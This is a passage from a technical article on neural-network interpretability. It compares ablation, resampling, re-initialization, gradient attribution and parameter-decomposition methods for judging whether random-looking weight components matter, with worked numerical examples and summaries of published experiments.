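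If the replacement has the same variance as the original entries and a correlation of ρ with them, its squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times that of removing the matrix. Shuffling the magnitudes of normally distributed weights while keeping each sign in place gives ρ = 2/π ≈ 0.64. The squared error is then about 0.73 times that of removing the matrix, and the readout of a random channel keeps about 64% of its signal. Weights with heavier tails keep less of the signal. If their magnitudes follow an exponential distribution, ρ is 0.5 and the shuffle causes as much squared error as removing the matrix.

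Resampling can do less damage than ablation because it preserves the typical size of the activations, which ablation reduces. If the network mainly needs activations of a certain size, a fresh draw may work nearly as well as the original weights.

### Combining ablation and resampling

Each test has two possible outcomes. The table assumes that the later layers stay fixed.

| Ablation | Resampling | What follows |
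|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | The component is disposable, and the network tolerates noise in its place. |
| Harmless | Harmful | The component is disposable, but the network is sensitive to noise in its place. |
| Harmful | Harmless | The network needs something that the draw preserved, such as the size of the activations. |
| Harmful | Harmful | The network needs something that the draw did not preserve, which may be a learned pattern or a random channel. |

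A component can be harmless to remove but harmful to resample if training has made its weights nearly orthogonal to its input activations. The component then outputs almost nothing, but a fresh draw with the same variance points in all directions and adds noise. The same result can occur by accident because resampling noise does about twice as much damage as removing it. If the tolerance is 0.01 and ablation does 0.007 of damage, resampling will do about 0.014. Allowing twice the tolerance for resampling avoids this.

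If both tests harm the network, the component could be either a learned pattern or a random channel, because later layers have adapted to its signal in either case and a fresh draw destroys that signal. Telling them apart requires letting the later layers adapt to the new draw.

### Letting later layers adjust

The tester can resample the layer's weights and leave the rest of the network unchanged, resample them and refit only the next layer, or resample them and retrain everything. These experiments test different things, and only the first tests whether the existing network depends on the layer's original values.

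Refitting the next layer tests whether the draw was an interchangeable channel. Let h be the original activations that enter the next layer, h′ the activations after resampling, and Z the next layer's weight matrix. The refit looks for a matrix Z′ that gives nearly the same output from h′ as Z gave from h. Least squares has the solution

Z′ = Z E[hh′ᵀ] (E[h′h′ᵀ])⁻¹,

if the last matrix has an inverse. This requires activations from both versions of the network but no labels or gradient descent. If performance returns, the resampled layer still passes on what the network needs, and the damage came from a mismatch with the next layer.

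However, least squares can also compensate for replacing a learned layer. Suppose the data span 200 directions and a layer with 1,000 outputs has no nonlinear function after it. Almost any random matrix of that shape preserves all 200 directions, so Z′ can compensate exactly for the replacement, whether the original matrix was random or learned. The test would then show only that the new matrix preserved the information in the data.

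A stricter refit allows only a rotation T of the new activations, possibly with a reflection. If E[hh′ᵀ] = USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, the best choice is T = UVᵀ, and the next layer's weights change from Z to ZT. A rotation can't amplify one direction relative to another, so it can't restore learned stretching that the fresh draw lost.

The refit also needs a control with the component set to zero. If the next layer performs equally well when refitted without the component, the network could have worked without any channel there.

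Retraining everything tests only whether some network of this design can learn the task with a different draw, which is a much weaker question. Ordinary training from a new random seed already tests this. Two networks trained from different seeds can reach the same accuracy even though neither would work with a layer from the other.

### Putting back the original draw

When the starting weights are available, restoring them is another useful control. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers and then replaced one layer at a time without further training. In what they call re-initialization, they restored the layer's values from before training. In re-randomization, they drew new values from the same distribution. Neither replacement contains anything learned from the data, but the rest of the network developed alongside a layer that started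 from the original values.

In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Re-initializing the first layer also severely damaged the network, but the layers above it tolerated re-initialization.

This is direct evidence that an ordinarily trained network can depend on its starting draw. The network could do without the changes training made to any one upper layer, but it needed that layer's original random values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such layers act as random projections followed by nonlinear functions. The result extends the earlier experiments with frozen layers, since here every layer was free to train.

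This applies only to one layer at a time. In a network with five hidden layers, restoring all the layers above the first to their starting values together did serious damage. Restoring every other layer worked much better, so about half the layers could be restored at once. The learned changes in different layers may partly substitute for one another, like the interacting components in the section on ablation.

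The upper layers became more tolerant as the networks grew wider. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify than digits. The pattern is also not universal, since resetting one layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points in the network of Thamm and colleagues. The main experiments by Zhang and colleagues did not use weight decay, which would have shrunk the starting weights. However, layers still differed sharply in their tolerance in larger networks trained with weight decay.

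How far a layer's weights moved during training did not clearly predict whether the layer would tolerate re-initialization, so the size of a change is not a reliable sign of whether it matters.

Residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a copy of its input, gave a different result. The blocks that tolerated re-initialization also tolerated fresh draws, which fits the case where the component is disposable and the network tolerates noise in its place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the copied input dominates the block's own output, so a random block barely disturbs the signal.

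They also trained some networks with many of these blocks frozen at random values, and others without those blocks. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The number in each network's name is its depth, and the third column gives the average error when they re-initialized one block at a time after normal training.

| Network | Fully trained | One block re-initialized | Blocks frozen | Blocks missing |
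|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet101 | 32.8% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

On ImageNet, the two deeper networks did better with frozen random blocks than without those blocks. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the random projections were necessary to maintain accuracy. But in ResNet50, keeping the random blocks raised the error by about three points compared with leaving them out. On CIFAR-10, keeping them was no better than leaving them out in the deeper networks, and was again worse in ResNet50. A random block can help when the layers around it learn to use it, but this depends on the network and the task.

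### Sampling a whole network from weight covariances

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, resampled every hidden layer of a classifier and kept only the weight covariances. Their network had seven hidden layers with fixed spatial filters, and training determined how to combine the filters' outputs. They built a new network from the trained one in four steps:

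1. Estimate the covariance of each trained layer's weights.
2. Draw a new first layer from a normal distribution with the first layer's covariance.
3. Run the training images through it and find the rotation that best maps its activations onto those of the trained network.
4. Use this rotation to express the next layer's covariance in the new network's coordinates, draw the next layer from it, and continue to the end.

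The last step also rotates the final classifier. The result, called a rainbow network, needs no gradient descent after the original training. The rotations correct the mismatch that would otherwise make each freshly drawn layer's output unusable by the next layer.

At the largest width tested, the trained network classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the sampled one 85%. Retraining only the final classifier raised the sampled network's accuracy to 89%. Most of the accuracy therefore depended on the covariances and the alignment between layers, while the individual weights were largely interchangeable.

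It is harder to say how much the learned covariances contributed. Guth and colleagues note that most comparable methods with unlearned features score below 83%, but also cite one that scores 90%. Sampling the same network without the learned covariances would give a more direct comparison.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the error after rotation shrinks as the layers widen. For one layer of width d, their bound on the mean squared error is proportional to d^(−η), where η is at most 1/4. Even with η = 1/4, halving the bound requires a layer 16 times as wide. They think the bound may be pessimistic, and their measured errors fell with width.

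The method worked less well in narrower networks and proved inadequate for ImageNet at practical widths. The activations of different residual networks trained on ImageNet did not match well in the last few layers, even after rotation. The error was about as large as the activations themselves. A normal distribution with the right covariance may leave out too much in these layers, for example neurons that specialize in particular objects.

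Guth and colleagues also divided the covariance out of the trained weights by computing WK^(−1/2), where K is the covariance estimated from 50 networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, this nearly recovered the random initialization. Training had stretched the initial weights along a few directions but barely changed the neurons' positions relative to one another. The division also removed most of the spectral outliers. In the sixth layer, the share of eigenvalues of WᵀW outside the Marchenko–Pastur range fell from more than 25% to 8%. A trained matrix can therefore have many outliers and still contain its random initialization nearly intact.

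In a smaller network with three hidden layers, accuracy depended on about 30 of the 128 directions in the second layer. Removing the rest, which followed the Marchenko–Pastur law, did not reduce accuracy. The learned covariance identifies those 30 directions, but it doesn't determine how each neuron combines them. If training had also preserved the starting random draw in this network, those combinations would come from the same random numbers as the directions that can be removed.

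### Shuffling the magnitudes but keeping the signs

In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a matrix's function depends on its signs. They trained classifiers with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to tell two classes of images apart. For handwritten digits, the easy task was to distinguish 0 from 7 and the hard task was to distinguish 7 from 9. They trained 100 networks on each task, then shuffled the weights in seven ways without retraining.

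Accuracy stayed high only under shuffles that preserved the arrangement of positive and negative weights. Accuracy fell to chance under one of the other shuffles, which kept the overall distribution of weights and the number of positive and negative weights at every neuron but changed which weights were positive.

Jankowski and colleagues conclude that the signs matter more than the exact magnitudes. That may be right for these networks, but keeping the signs also keeps much of the original matrix. For normally distributed weights, the redrawn matrix has a correlation of 0.64 with the original, which would let much of the signal through even if the matrix were a purely random channel. Their result therefore doesn't show that the network would still work with any random matrix that has suitable statistics.

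The outcome also depended on which digits the network had to tell apart. Replacing every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign barely affected the classification of 0 and 3, but reduced accuracy on 1 and 7 to about 50%, which is chance. The sign-preserving shuffle produced a similar ranking of digit pairs. This is probably because similar images differ by only a small signal, which the noise from changing the magnitudes can easily overwhelm. A tester who used only easy examples would underestimate how much the magnitudes matter.

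Jankowski and colleagues repeated the test on individual layers of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to find names in text. The sign-preserving shuffle had almost no effect on the later layers. A shuffle that preserved only the overall share of positive weights had reduced the small classifiers to chance, but DistilBERT still performed reasonably well after it. They attribute this to residual connections, which let the signal bypass the shuffled weights.

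The deepest layers also tolerated the removal of a very large share of their weights, so they may be largely unnecessary for this task. If so, the shuffle's success is weak evidence about whether signs matter. Ablating each layer completely would help to show whether the task needs it.

### A random matrix that made the task easier

In the compressed computation model, a random matrix affected the result in an unexpected way. Braun and colleagues introduced this small network in 2025 to test parameter decomposition. It has 100 inputs, most of them zero on any example, and only 50 ReLU neurons. For each input xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection carries the inputs to the output, so the neurons appear to need to compute only ReLU(xᵢ).

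The simplest strategy is to compute the ReLU of 50 inputs exactly and ignore the other 50. When an input is active, its value is uniform between −1 and 1, so ReLU(xᵢ)² averages 1/6. Ignoring half of the inputs gives an average squared error of half that, or about 0.083 per active input. The trained model's error was lower, at about 0.06, and its weights treated all the inputs alike. It therefore seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition.

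The model also contains a fixed random matrix E, which assigns each input a random direction of length one in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The transpose of E reads the inputs back out. The typical overlap between two directions is about 0.03, so the residual connection delivers a slightly mixed version of x. To correct it, the neurons have to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EEᵀ

and each row of E is the direction of one input. M is a symmetric matrix with small random-looking entries and zeros on the diagonal.

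In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) trained a simpler network directly on this target and tried different versions of M. The network did no better than the simple strategy when M was zero, but it showed the same general advantage as the original model when M had independent random entries. Using a random symmetric matrix for M reproduced the original loss almost exactly.

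They retrained the network for each M, so these experiments show that the gain does not require one particular draw. The matrix's statistics did matter, including its symmetry and the size of its entries. As they increased the entries from zero, the loss fell almost linearly at first, then rose again at larger values. To compare types of matrix, they used the entry size that gave each random matrix its lowest loss, which was close to the size of the entries in the original M.

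Other draws of M work after retraining, but a trained network is fitted to its own M. Its neurons' input and output directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues. When Bhagat and colleagues took a trained network and continued training it on the task with M = 0, the loss immediately rose to at least that of the simple strategy. A fresh M would have a different subspace, so swapping it in while keeping the old neurons fixed should lose most of the gain.

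They had not fully worked out the mechanism, but a short calculation suggests why mixing makes the task easier. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the linear part of the target is (I/2 + M)x. Along a direction where M has a negative eigenvalue, the two terms partly cancel, so ignoring that direction adds less error. The network can then use its 50 neurons for the directions where the terms reinforce each other.

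In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the task so that the network did appear to compute in superposition. They removed the residual connection, which also removes M from the target, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, so ignoring half the inputs incurs a high loss. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well. With squared error and no residual connection, it still learned half the functions and ignored the rest.

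When the follow-up restored the random embedding E without the residual connection, training produced essentially the same solution. The follow-up therefore calls the embedding incidental. E loses no information about the 100 inputs, and the trainable layers can compensate for it. In the original model, the same kind of random matrix was the source of the gain. This difference does not come from the loss alone, because the follow-up also changed the residual connection.

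In the new solution, each input activates a set of five to seven neurons, called a codeword, and the decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse (the best available linear inverse) of the encoder. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes this as a linear readout, so it resembles how later layers read a random channel.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then replaced the learned codewords with random ones. For each set of random codewords, they used a pseudoinverse decoder and fitted only three numbers: the encoder weight for neurons in a codeword, the encoder weight for all other neurons, and the scale of the decoder. This is a form of resampling with refitting. The table gives the loss, relative to the fully trained network, for random codewords of five neurons each.

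| Codewords | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, with every neuron in equally many codewords | 1.67 |
| Random, with reduced overlaps between codewords | 1.36 |
| Random, with both properties | 1.12 |
| Learned | 1.13 |

Random codewords that matched the learned ones only in length gave a loss of 1.90, which alone would have suggested that the network needed its particular codewords. When the random codewords also shared the neurons evenly and overlapped little, they worked as well as the learned ones. The remaining gap of about 12% comes from the individual weights and the decoder, which the three fitted numbers don't fully reproduce.

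## Estimating a component's effect from gradients

Testing components by ablation takes one run of the network per component. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has only four layers, but its 24 weight matrices outside the embeddings have 768 singular components each, so testing them all takes 18,432 runs for every batch of text. Attribution estimates all of these effects on a given output from one forward and one backward pass. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) describe the aim as estimating each component's counterfactual impact on a given prediction, which ablation measures directly.

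### The first-order formula

Let f be one output of the network on one input, such as the logit of one token. Its gradient ∂f/∂W shows how fast f changes with each weight. Removing a component A changes the weights from W to W − A. If the gradient stayed constant along the way, f would fall by

a = ⟨∂f/∂W, A⟩ = Σ (∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ)Aᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all entries of the matrix. This number is the attribution of A to f.

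For a single layer the gradient is δxᵀ, as before, except that δ is now the gradient of f with respect to the layer's output. For a singular component σuvᵀ, the formula becomes

a = σ(vᵀx)(δᵀu).

The component's output along u is σ(vᵀx), and δᵀu measures how strongly f responds to output in that direction. The score σ²vᵀCv from the first section leaves out this response. A language model applies the same matrix at every position in the text, so the tester sums the product σ(vᵀx)(δᵀu) over positions.

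The formula is exact if f is linear in the component with all other weights fixed. It can be inexact if f is nonlinear. For example, if f is the single neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and the component is the weight 2 on x₁, the attribution is 2x₁ when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Output after removal | Actual drop | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
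| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

On the first input, the neuron stays on throughout the removal and the estimate is right. On the second, the neuron switches off partway through, so the estimate is twice the actual drop. On the third, the neuron is off until the removal switches it on, so the estimate is zero even though the output changes.

The formula can be wrong for a component that spans two layers, even in a network with no nonlinear functions. If f = w₂w₁x and w₁, w₂ and x are all 1, removing both weights lowers f from 1 to 0, but their attributions add up to 2.

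*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) explains that the first-order prediction for removing a set of weights is the sum of the predictions for each weight, ignoring higher-order interactions. One set of gradients is therefore enough to estimate the effect of removing any group of components, however the tester divides the matrix.

### Why the average loss gradient is uninformative

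Attributing the loss, averaged over the data, to components is a poor way to tell which ones matter, because training reduces this loss until its gradient is close to zero. The gradient's inner product with any component is then also close to zero, whether or not the network needs that component.

Suppose a network has one weight, f = wx, and the data contain the input x = 1 twice, with targets 3 and 1. With the loss ½(f − target)², the best weight is 2. At that weight, the loss gradients on the two examples are −1 and 1, which average to zero, so the averaged attribution is zero. But removing the weight raises the average loss from 0.5 to 2.5.

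Weight decay makes the result look more informative than it is. Plain gradient descent with decay rate λ settles where the average loss gradient equals −λW. The predicted rise in loss from removing a singular component is then

λ⟨W, σuvᵀ⟩ = λσ².

The scores would rank the components by singular value, which the tester could do without gradients. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, and Adam rescales the gradients, so actual scores will follow this order less closely.

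This mistake is easy to make because a common pruning score has this form. The appendix of *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a "Taylor importance" that averages each weight's gradient over the data, multiplies the average by the weight and only then takes the absolute value. A few lines earlier, the appendix drops the average gradient from its derivation because it is approximately zero.

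Compression methods also use averaged gradients. *IO-SVD* (2026) ranks singular components of a reweighted matrix by the magnitude of the predicted change in loss. Abbasi and colleagues keep the sign of the change, so their method predicts that removing some components will lower the loss. The average gradient may not be zero on these methods' calibration texts, which can differ from the training data. Still, a small first-order score is weak evidence that a component can be removed safely. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites earlier findings that removing units with small first-order scores, especially in deeper layers, can noticeably raise the loss.

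### Squaring on each input

The remedy is to attribute the network's output on each input separately, then average the squared attributions. In the one-weight example, the attribution to f is 2 on both inputs, so the mean square is 4. Half of that is 2, which equals the rise in loss.

Squaring the attributions to the loss would also give 4 here, but only because the network's errors have size 1. If the targets are 2.1 and 1.9, the best weight is still 2 and removing it still raises the loss by 2, but the attributions to the loss shrink to −0.2 and 0.2, and half their mean square is only 0.02. A network that fits its data well has small loss gradients on every example, so the tester should use attributions to the outputs instead.

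In a language model, the attributions to the logits predict the KL divergence that removal would cause. If aₜ is the component's attribution to the logit of token t, and pₜ is that token's predicted probability, then for small changes

KL ≈ ½ Σₜ pₜ(aₜ − ā)², where ā = Σₜ pₜaₜ.

Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have probability 0.5, and the component adds 0.2 to the logit of "cup" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit of "glass". The formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.020, and the actual divergence after removing the component is 0.0199. A component that adds the same amount to every logit gets a score of zero, which is correct because it doesn't change the probabilities.

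This score is half of AᵀFA, where A is written as one long vector and F is the Fisher information matrix. F is the average product of the gradients of log pₜ with themselves, with t drawn from the network's own predictions. That gives a cheap way to run the test:

1. Run the network on an input and record the activation x that enters each matrix.
2. Draw a token from the predicted probabilities and backpropagate its log probability, recording δ at the output of each matrix.
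3. For each component, add up σ(vᵀx)(δᵀu) over the positions in the text.
4. Square this sum, average the squares over many inputs and halve the result.
5. Ablate a sample of components, including some with low scores, and compare.

Using the actual next token in step 2 would bring back the problem of the well-fitted network.

Although the method uses only first derivatives, it estimates a second-order effect. The full expansion of the loss after removing A is

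ΔL ≈ −⟨∇L, A⟩ + ½AᵀHA,

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss. Once the first term is near zero, the second term predicts the damage. Computing H for a large network is impractical, and the Fisher matrix is a common substitute. The KL divergence from the original network has no first-order term at all, because it is zero at the original weights and can't go lower.

For a group of components, the tester should add the attributions on each input before squaring, so that opposite effects can cancel.

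### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used per-input attribution to split up a whole network. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components P₁, P₂, and so on. Each component is as long as θ, so it can span several layers. Training repeats six steps:

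1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs.
2. Backpropagate every output fₒ separately to get its gradient with respect to all the weights.
3. Score each component on each input by A_c(x) = √((1/d) Σₒ ⟨∂fₒ/∂θ, P_c⟩²), where d is the number of outputs.
4. Keep the highest-scoring components across the batch and add up those kept for each input to make a new set of weights.
5. Run the network with these weights and adjust the components to reduce the difference from the original output.
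6. Also adjust the components so that together they add up to θ, and so that the ones in use have low rank.

Squaring in step 3 keeps a component's positive and negative effects on different outputs from cancelling. Step 2 takes one backward pass per output, which is manageable for a toy network but not for a language model with 50,000 possible tokens. Braun and colleagues suggest that a random sampling technique might reduce this to one pass. For example, one can multiply each output by a random sign, add the results and backpropagate from the total. The squared attribution to this total, averaged over random signs, equals the sum of the squared attributions to the individual outputs.

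The score also counts every output equally, so in a language model it would share the weakness of logit distance that Xu found.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with only a small error. It often needed extensive tuning, and in a two-layer network some components combined two computations. Braun and colleagues suggest that the method may be fragile partly because its attributions are inaccurate.

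Later in 2025, three of the same researchers replaced APD with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which uses masking instead of attribution. Their reasons include the amount of computation APD needs and the difficulty of choosing how many components to keep. Citing earlier work, they also say that gradient attribution often approximates true causal importance poorly and that attribution methods sometimes fail basic sanity checks.

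Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran sanity checks that randomized the weights of image classifiers and tested whether maps of the important pixels changed. Some maps barely changed, but those based on the plain gradient did change, so the failures are mainly evidence against methods that alter the backward pass. Poor agreement with ablation is a stronger reason to doubt gradient estimates.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

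Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. both warn about saturation, where a function is so flat that its gradient is almost zero. Their example is the softmax in an attention head, which turns scores into the proportion the head draws from each earlier position.

Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions, and one component provides the whole difference of 10 between their scores. The softmax gives the preferred position a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.99995. The slope there is about 0.000045, so the component's attribution is 10 × 0.000045 = 0.00045. Removing the component makes the scores equal and lowers the weight to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times the attribution. The component appears removable because its large contribution puts the softmax where the slope is nearly zero.

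Integrated gradients, which Braun and colleagues mention as a possible remedy, average the gradient over the whole path from the original weights to the weights without A:

f(W) − f(W − A) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∂f/∂W at W − tA, A⟩ dt.

This equation is exact for a smooth function. In the softmax example, gradients at the midpoints of ten equal steps give 0.500, which is correct to three decimal places.

The repair is only partial because each component needs its own path. Computing ten gradients per component takes more computation than removing the component and running the network once, which gives the same answer. To save time, the tester has to shrink many components together along one shared path, but then each component gets a share of their joint effect instead of the effect of its own removal. For example, if two components each provide 5 of the score difference of 10, the shared path assigns each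 an effect of 0.25 on the attention weight. Removing either one alone lowers that weight by only 0.007, while removing both lowers it by 0.5.

Gradient methods in interpretability usually follow a path between activations. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version that moves in a straight line from one input to a contrasting one and adds up the gradients along the way. It also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any attribution method that is linear and complete (its attributions add up to the total change in output), such as integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes.

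### Agreement with ablation

Recent comparisons mostly concern parts of a network larger than singular components. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark in which each method ranks a model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or the connections between them. They kept the top-ranked parts, replaced the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting input, and measured how much of the preference for the right answer remained.

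Their own method learns the ranking by training masks. It did significantly better than every baseline they tuned, including integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the change in activation. It averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the second-best method, though this score has no upper limit and mostly reflects results on large sets of parts.

Gradient error can't be the only reason for the gap, because one of the baselines that lost uses no gradients. It replaces each part's activation on its own and measures the effect. Scoring parts one at a time seems to be a disadvantage in itself when the test removes many at once. Arora and colleagues also prove that their method, stopped after one training step, gives on average a version of integrated gradients, so its improvement over that version comes from the further training.

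In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) ranked whole layers using gradients, the rise in loss when they bypassed a layer, and the amount its weights changed during fine-tuning. In transformers, the gradient-based rankings agreed more with the bypass ranking than with the ranking by weight change. This supports gradient-based attribution as a measure of what the network uses, but agreement over whole layers could hide large errors on individual components.

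Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradient attribution to trace how information flows between subcomponents, and one of their examples allows a small check of it. In a prompt where the model should close an angle bracket, they removed the two subcomponents with the largest positive attributions to the bracket. The bracket's probability fell from 0.547 to 0.158 when they removed one, to 0.243 when they removed the other, and to 0.046 when they removed both. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19 before rounding. The joint drop is 3.22, so the effects add almost exactly, as a first-order estimate assumes. But this is one prompt, and testing only the highest-scoring subcomponents can't reveal any that attribution missed.

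### Decomposing the gradients themselves

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for structure in the gradients instead of the weights. For each input, they compute the gradient of the difference between the network's output on that input and its output on another randomly chosen input. They use a second input because the difference between an output and itself has zero gradient. They then learn a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them approximately reconstruct each gradient.

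Chrisman and colleagues tested whether these local directions still hold for large changes. In a network with four hidden layers that squares each of its five inputs, moving the weights a long way along one direction mainly changed the output for one input. The other outputs changed much less, and only after very large moves. In one block of a small language model, 100 directions left 40% of the gradient unexplained, which may be partly because 100 is too few. They suspect that local estimates work because large networks have more parameters than they need, and they expect the estimates to fail for some directions.

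A gradient shows which weight changes would alter the output, even where the weights are currently zero. To find out whether an existing random-looking component contributes anything, the tester still has to take the inner product of the gradient and that component.

### What attribution gives for a random channel

Suppose R is a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,000, and a later layer reads feature i with the column rᵢ, as in the section on random channels. When only feature i is present, the readout is about 1. With the reading weights fixed, the readout is linear in R, so the attribution of R exactly equals the effect of ablating it, which is also about 1. If no later layer reads R's output, δ is zero, so the attribution is zero even though the weights look just as random.

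The singular components of R are harder to judge. Their attributions to the readout are all positive and average 0.001, so at a tolerance of 0.01 almost every component would look removable on its own. Summing the 1,000 attributions before squaring gives about 1, but squaring each one before summing gives about 0.006, which misses nearly all of the channel's effect.

Attribution also works with the split W = WP + W(I − P) from the section on ablation. The attribution of W(I − P) is exactly zero, and WP has the whole score.

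The main risk comes from the step that removes interference, where a later layer has to ignore small readouts and respond to large ones. Suppose the layer applies ReLU(2r − 1) to a readout r. At r = 1, the attribution is 2 and the actual drop is 1, so the test still detects the channel. If the layer instead uses a steep S-shaped function, such as 1/(1 + e^(−20(r − 0.5))), the attribution is only 0.0009 because the function is nearly flat at r = 1, yet removing R lowers the output from almost 1 to almost 0. A random-looking component with a low attribution may therefore be carrying features through a saturated function, so the tester should ablate it, together with the components it works with, before discarding it.

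## What parameter decomposition does with random-looking weights

To ablate a component together with the components it works with, we need to know which ones those are. Singular components don't help much with this, because in a random channel each one carries a little of every feature. Parameter decomposition instead learns to write the weights as a sum of parts such that, on any one input, most of the parts can be removed, in any combination, without much effect on the network's output.

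### Learned parts and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent works like a singular component, except that the v's don't have to be perpendicular to each other, and neither do the u's. There can also be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

The method also trains a predictor for each subcomponent. From the value of vᵀx, it predicts the subcomponent's causal importance g on that input, where 1 means that the network needs all of it and 0 means that it can go. Training repeats five steps:

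1. Run the original network on an input and record the output.
2. Predict g for every subcomponent.
3. Draw a random r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and compute its mask, m = g + (1 − g)r.
4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add them up to form new weight matrices, and run the network with those.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictors to reduce three things: the difference between the two outputs (the reconstruction loss), the difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents, and the causal importances.

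A subcomponent with g = 1 always has a mask of 1. With g = 0.3, the mask can fall anywhere between 0.3 and 1, and with g = 0, it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without the penalty in step 5, the predictors could predict g = 1 for every subcomponent and reconstruct the output perfectly.

Masking removes weights, so it detects a component's effect in a saturated function better than gradient attribution does. In the earlier softmax example, one component supplied a score difference of 10, but its attribution to the attention weight was only 0.00045. Applying a uniform random mask to that component lowers the attention weight by 0.069 on average, about 150 times as much.

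Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model with a later version, adversarial parameter decomposition. It keeps the same scheme with four main changes:

- Half of the reconstruction loss comes from masks that an optimizer, the adversary, chooses to do as much damage as possible. It changes the r's by gradient ascent and keeps them between 0 and 1.
- A delta component holds whatever is left of each matrix after subtracting the subcomponents. Its causal importance is always 0.
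- An extra penalty falls on subcomponents that the network needs often, which encourages training to split a part that does two unrelated jobs.
- A single transformer predicts every causal importance from the activations that enter all the matrices. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes.

### Why every combination has to be removable

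Suppose part A adds 2 to a logit and part B subtracts 2 from it. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant parts at once would treat both as disposable. Removing only A lowers the logit by 2. Both methods count A and B as important because any mixture of masks must leave the output unchanged.

Random masks detect this pair easily because they change the logit by 2(m_A − m_B), which has a typical size of 0.82. They are much less effective at detecting many small pairs. With 1,000 pairs that each add and subtract 0.1, random masks typically move the logit by 1.3, while an adversary that keeps every A and removes every B moves it by 100. This is one reason to add the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without it, training produced decompositions in which some permitted masks made the output worse than random.

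The requirement matters especially for random-looking weights because it is easy to add random parts that cancel out. Adding a random matrix Z to one part and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged, so checking that the parts sum to the original weights isn't enough to rule Z out.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case. One could invent a separate set of weights for each training input that gives the right output on that input, and mark each set as needed only there. A last part, marked as never needed, would hold the original network's weights minus all the invented ones. Keeping only the needed part for each input would reproduce every output perfectly, yet the decomposition would label the entire working network as removable. Masks that leave some of the unneeded parts switched on reveal the problem, because the invented weights then interfere with one another.

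For the same reason, good performance with only the needed parts switched on is weak evidence if training aimed for it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues leave this score out of the training loss because they say it would be easy to make it almost perfect without capturing more of the network's computation. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) include it in the loss alongside random masks. They decomposed GPT-2-small on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents.

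Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can write new computations into the unused parts. To discourage this, they mask random subsets of the layers so that no subcomponent can depend on the others being present. They also edited the original GPT-2-small to remove a few of the directions they had found, and the probability of the matching sport fell much more than the other sport's. This is better evidence that those directions matter than the reconstruction alone, though it doesn't show that the other weights are unnecessary for ordinary text.

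### Splitting a random channel by feature

Let R be a random matrix, and let its input x be a sum of a few of the features f₁, …, f_N. Suppose first that these directions are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are perpendicular to each other. If P keeps the part of an activation that lies in their span, then P = f₁f₁ᵀ + … + f_N f_Nᵀ, and

R = (Rf₁)f₁ᵀ + … + (Rf_N)f_Nᵀ + R(I − P).

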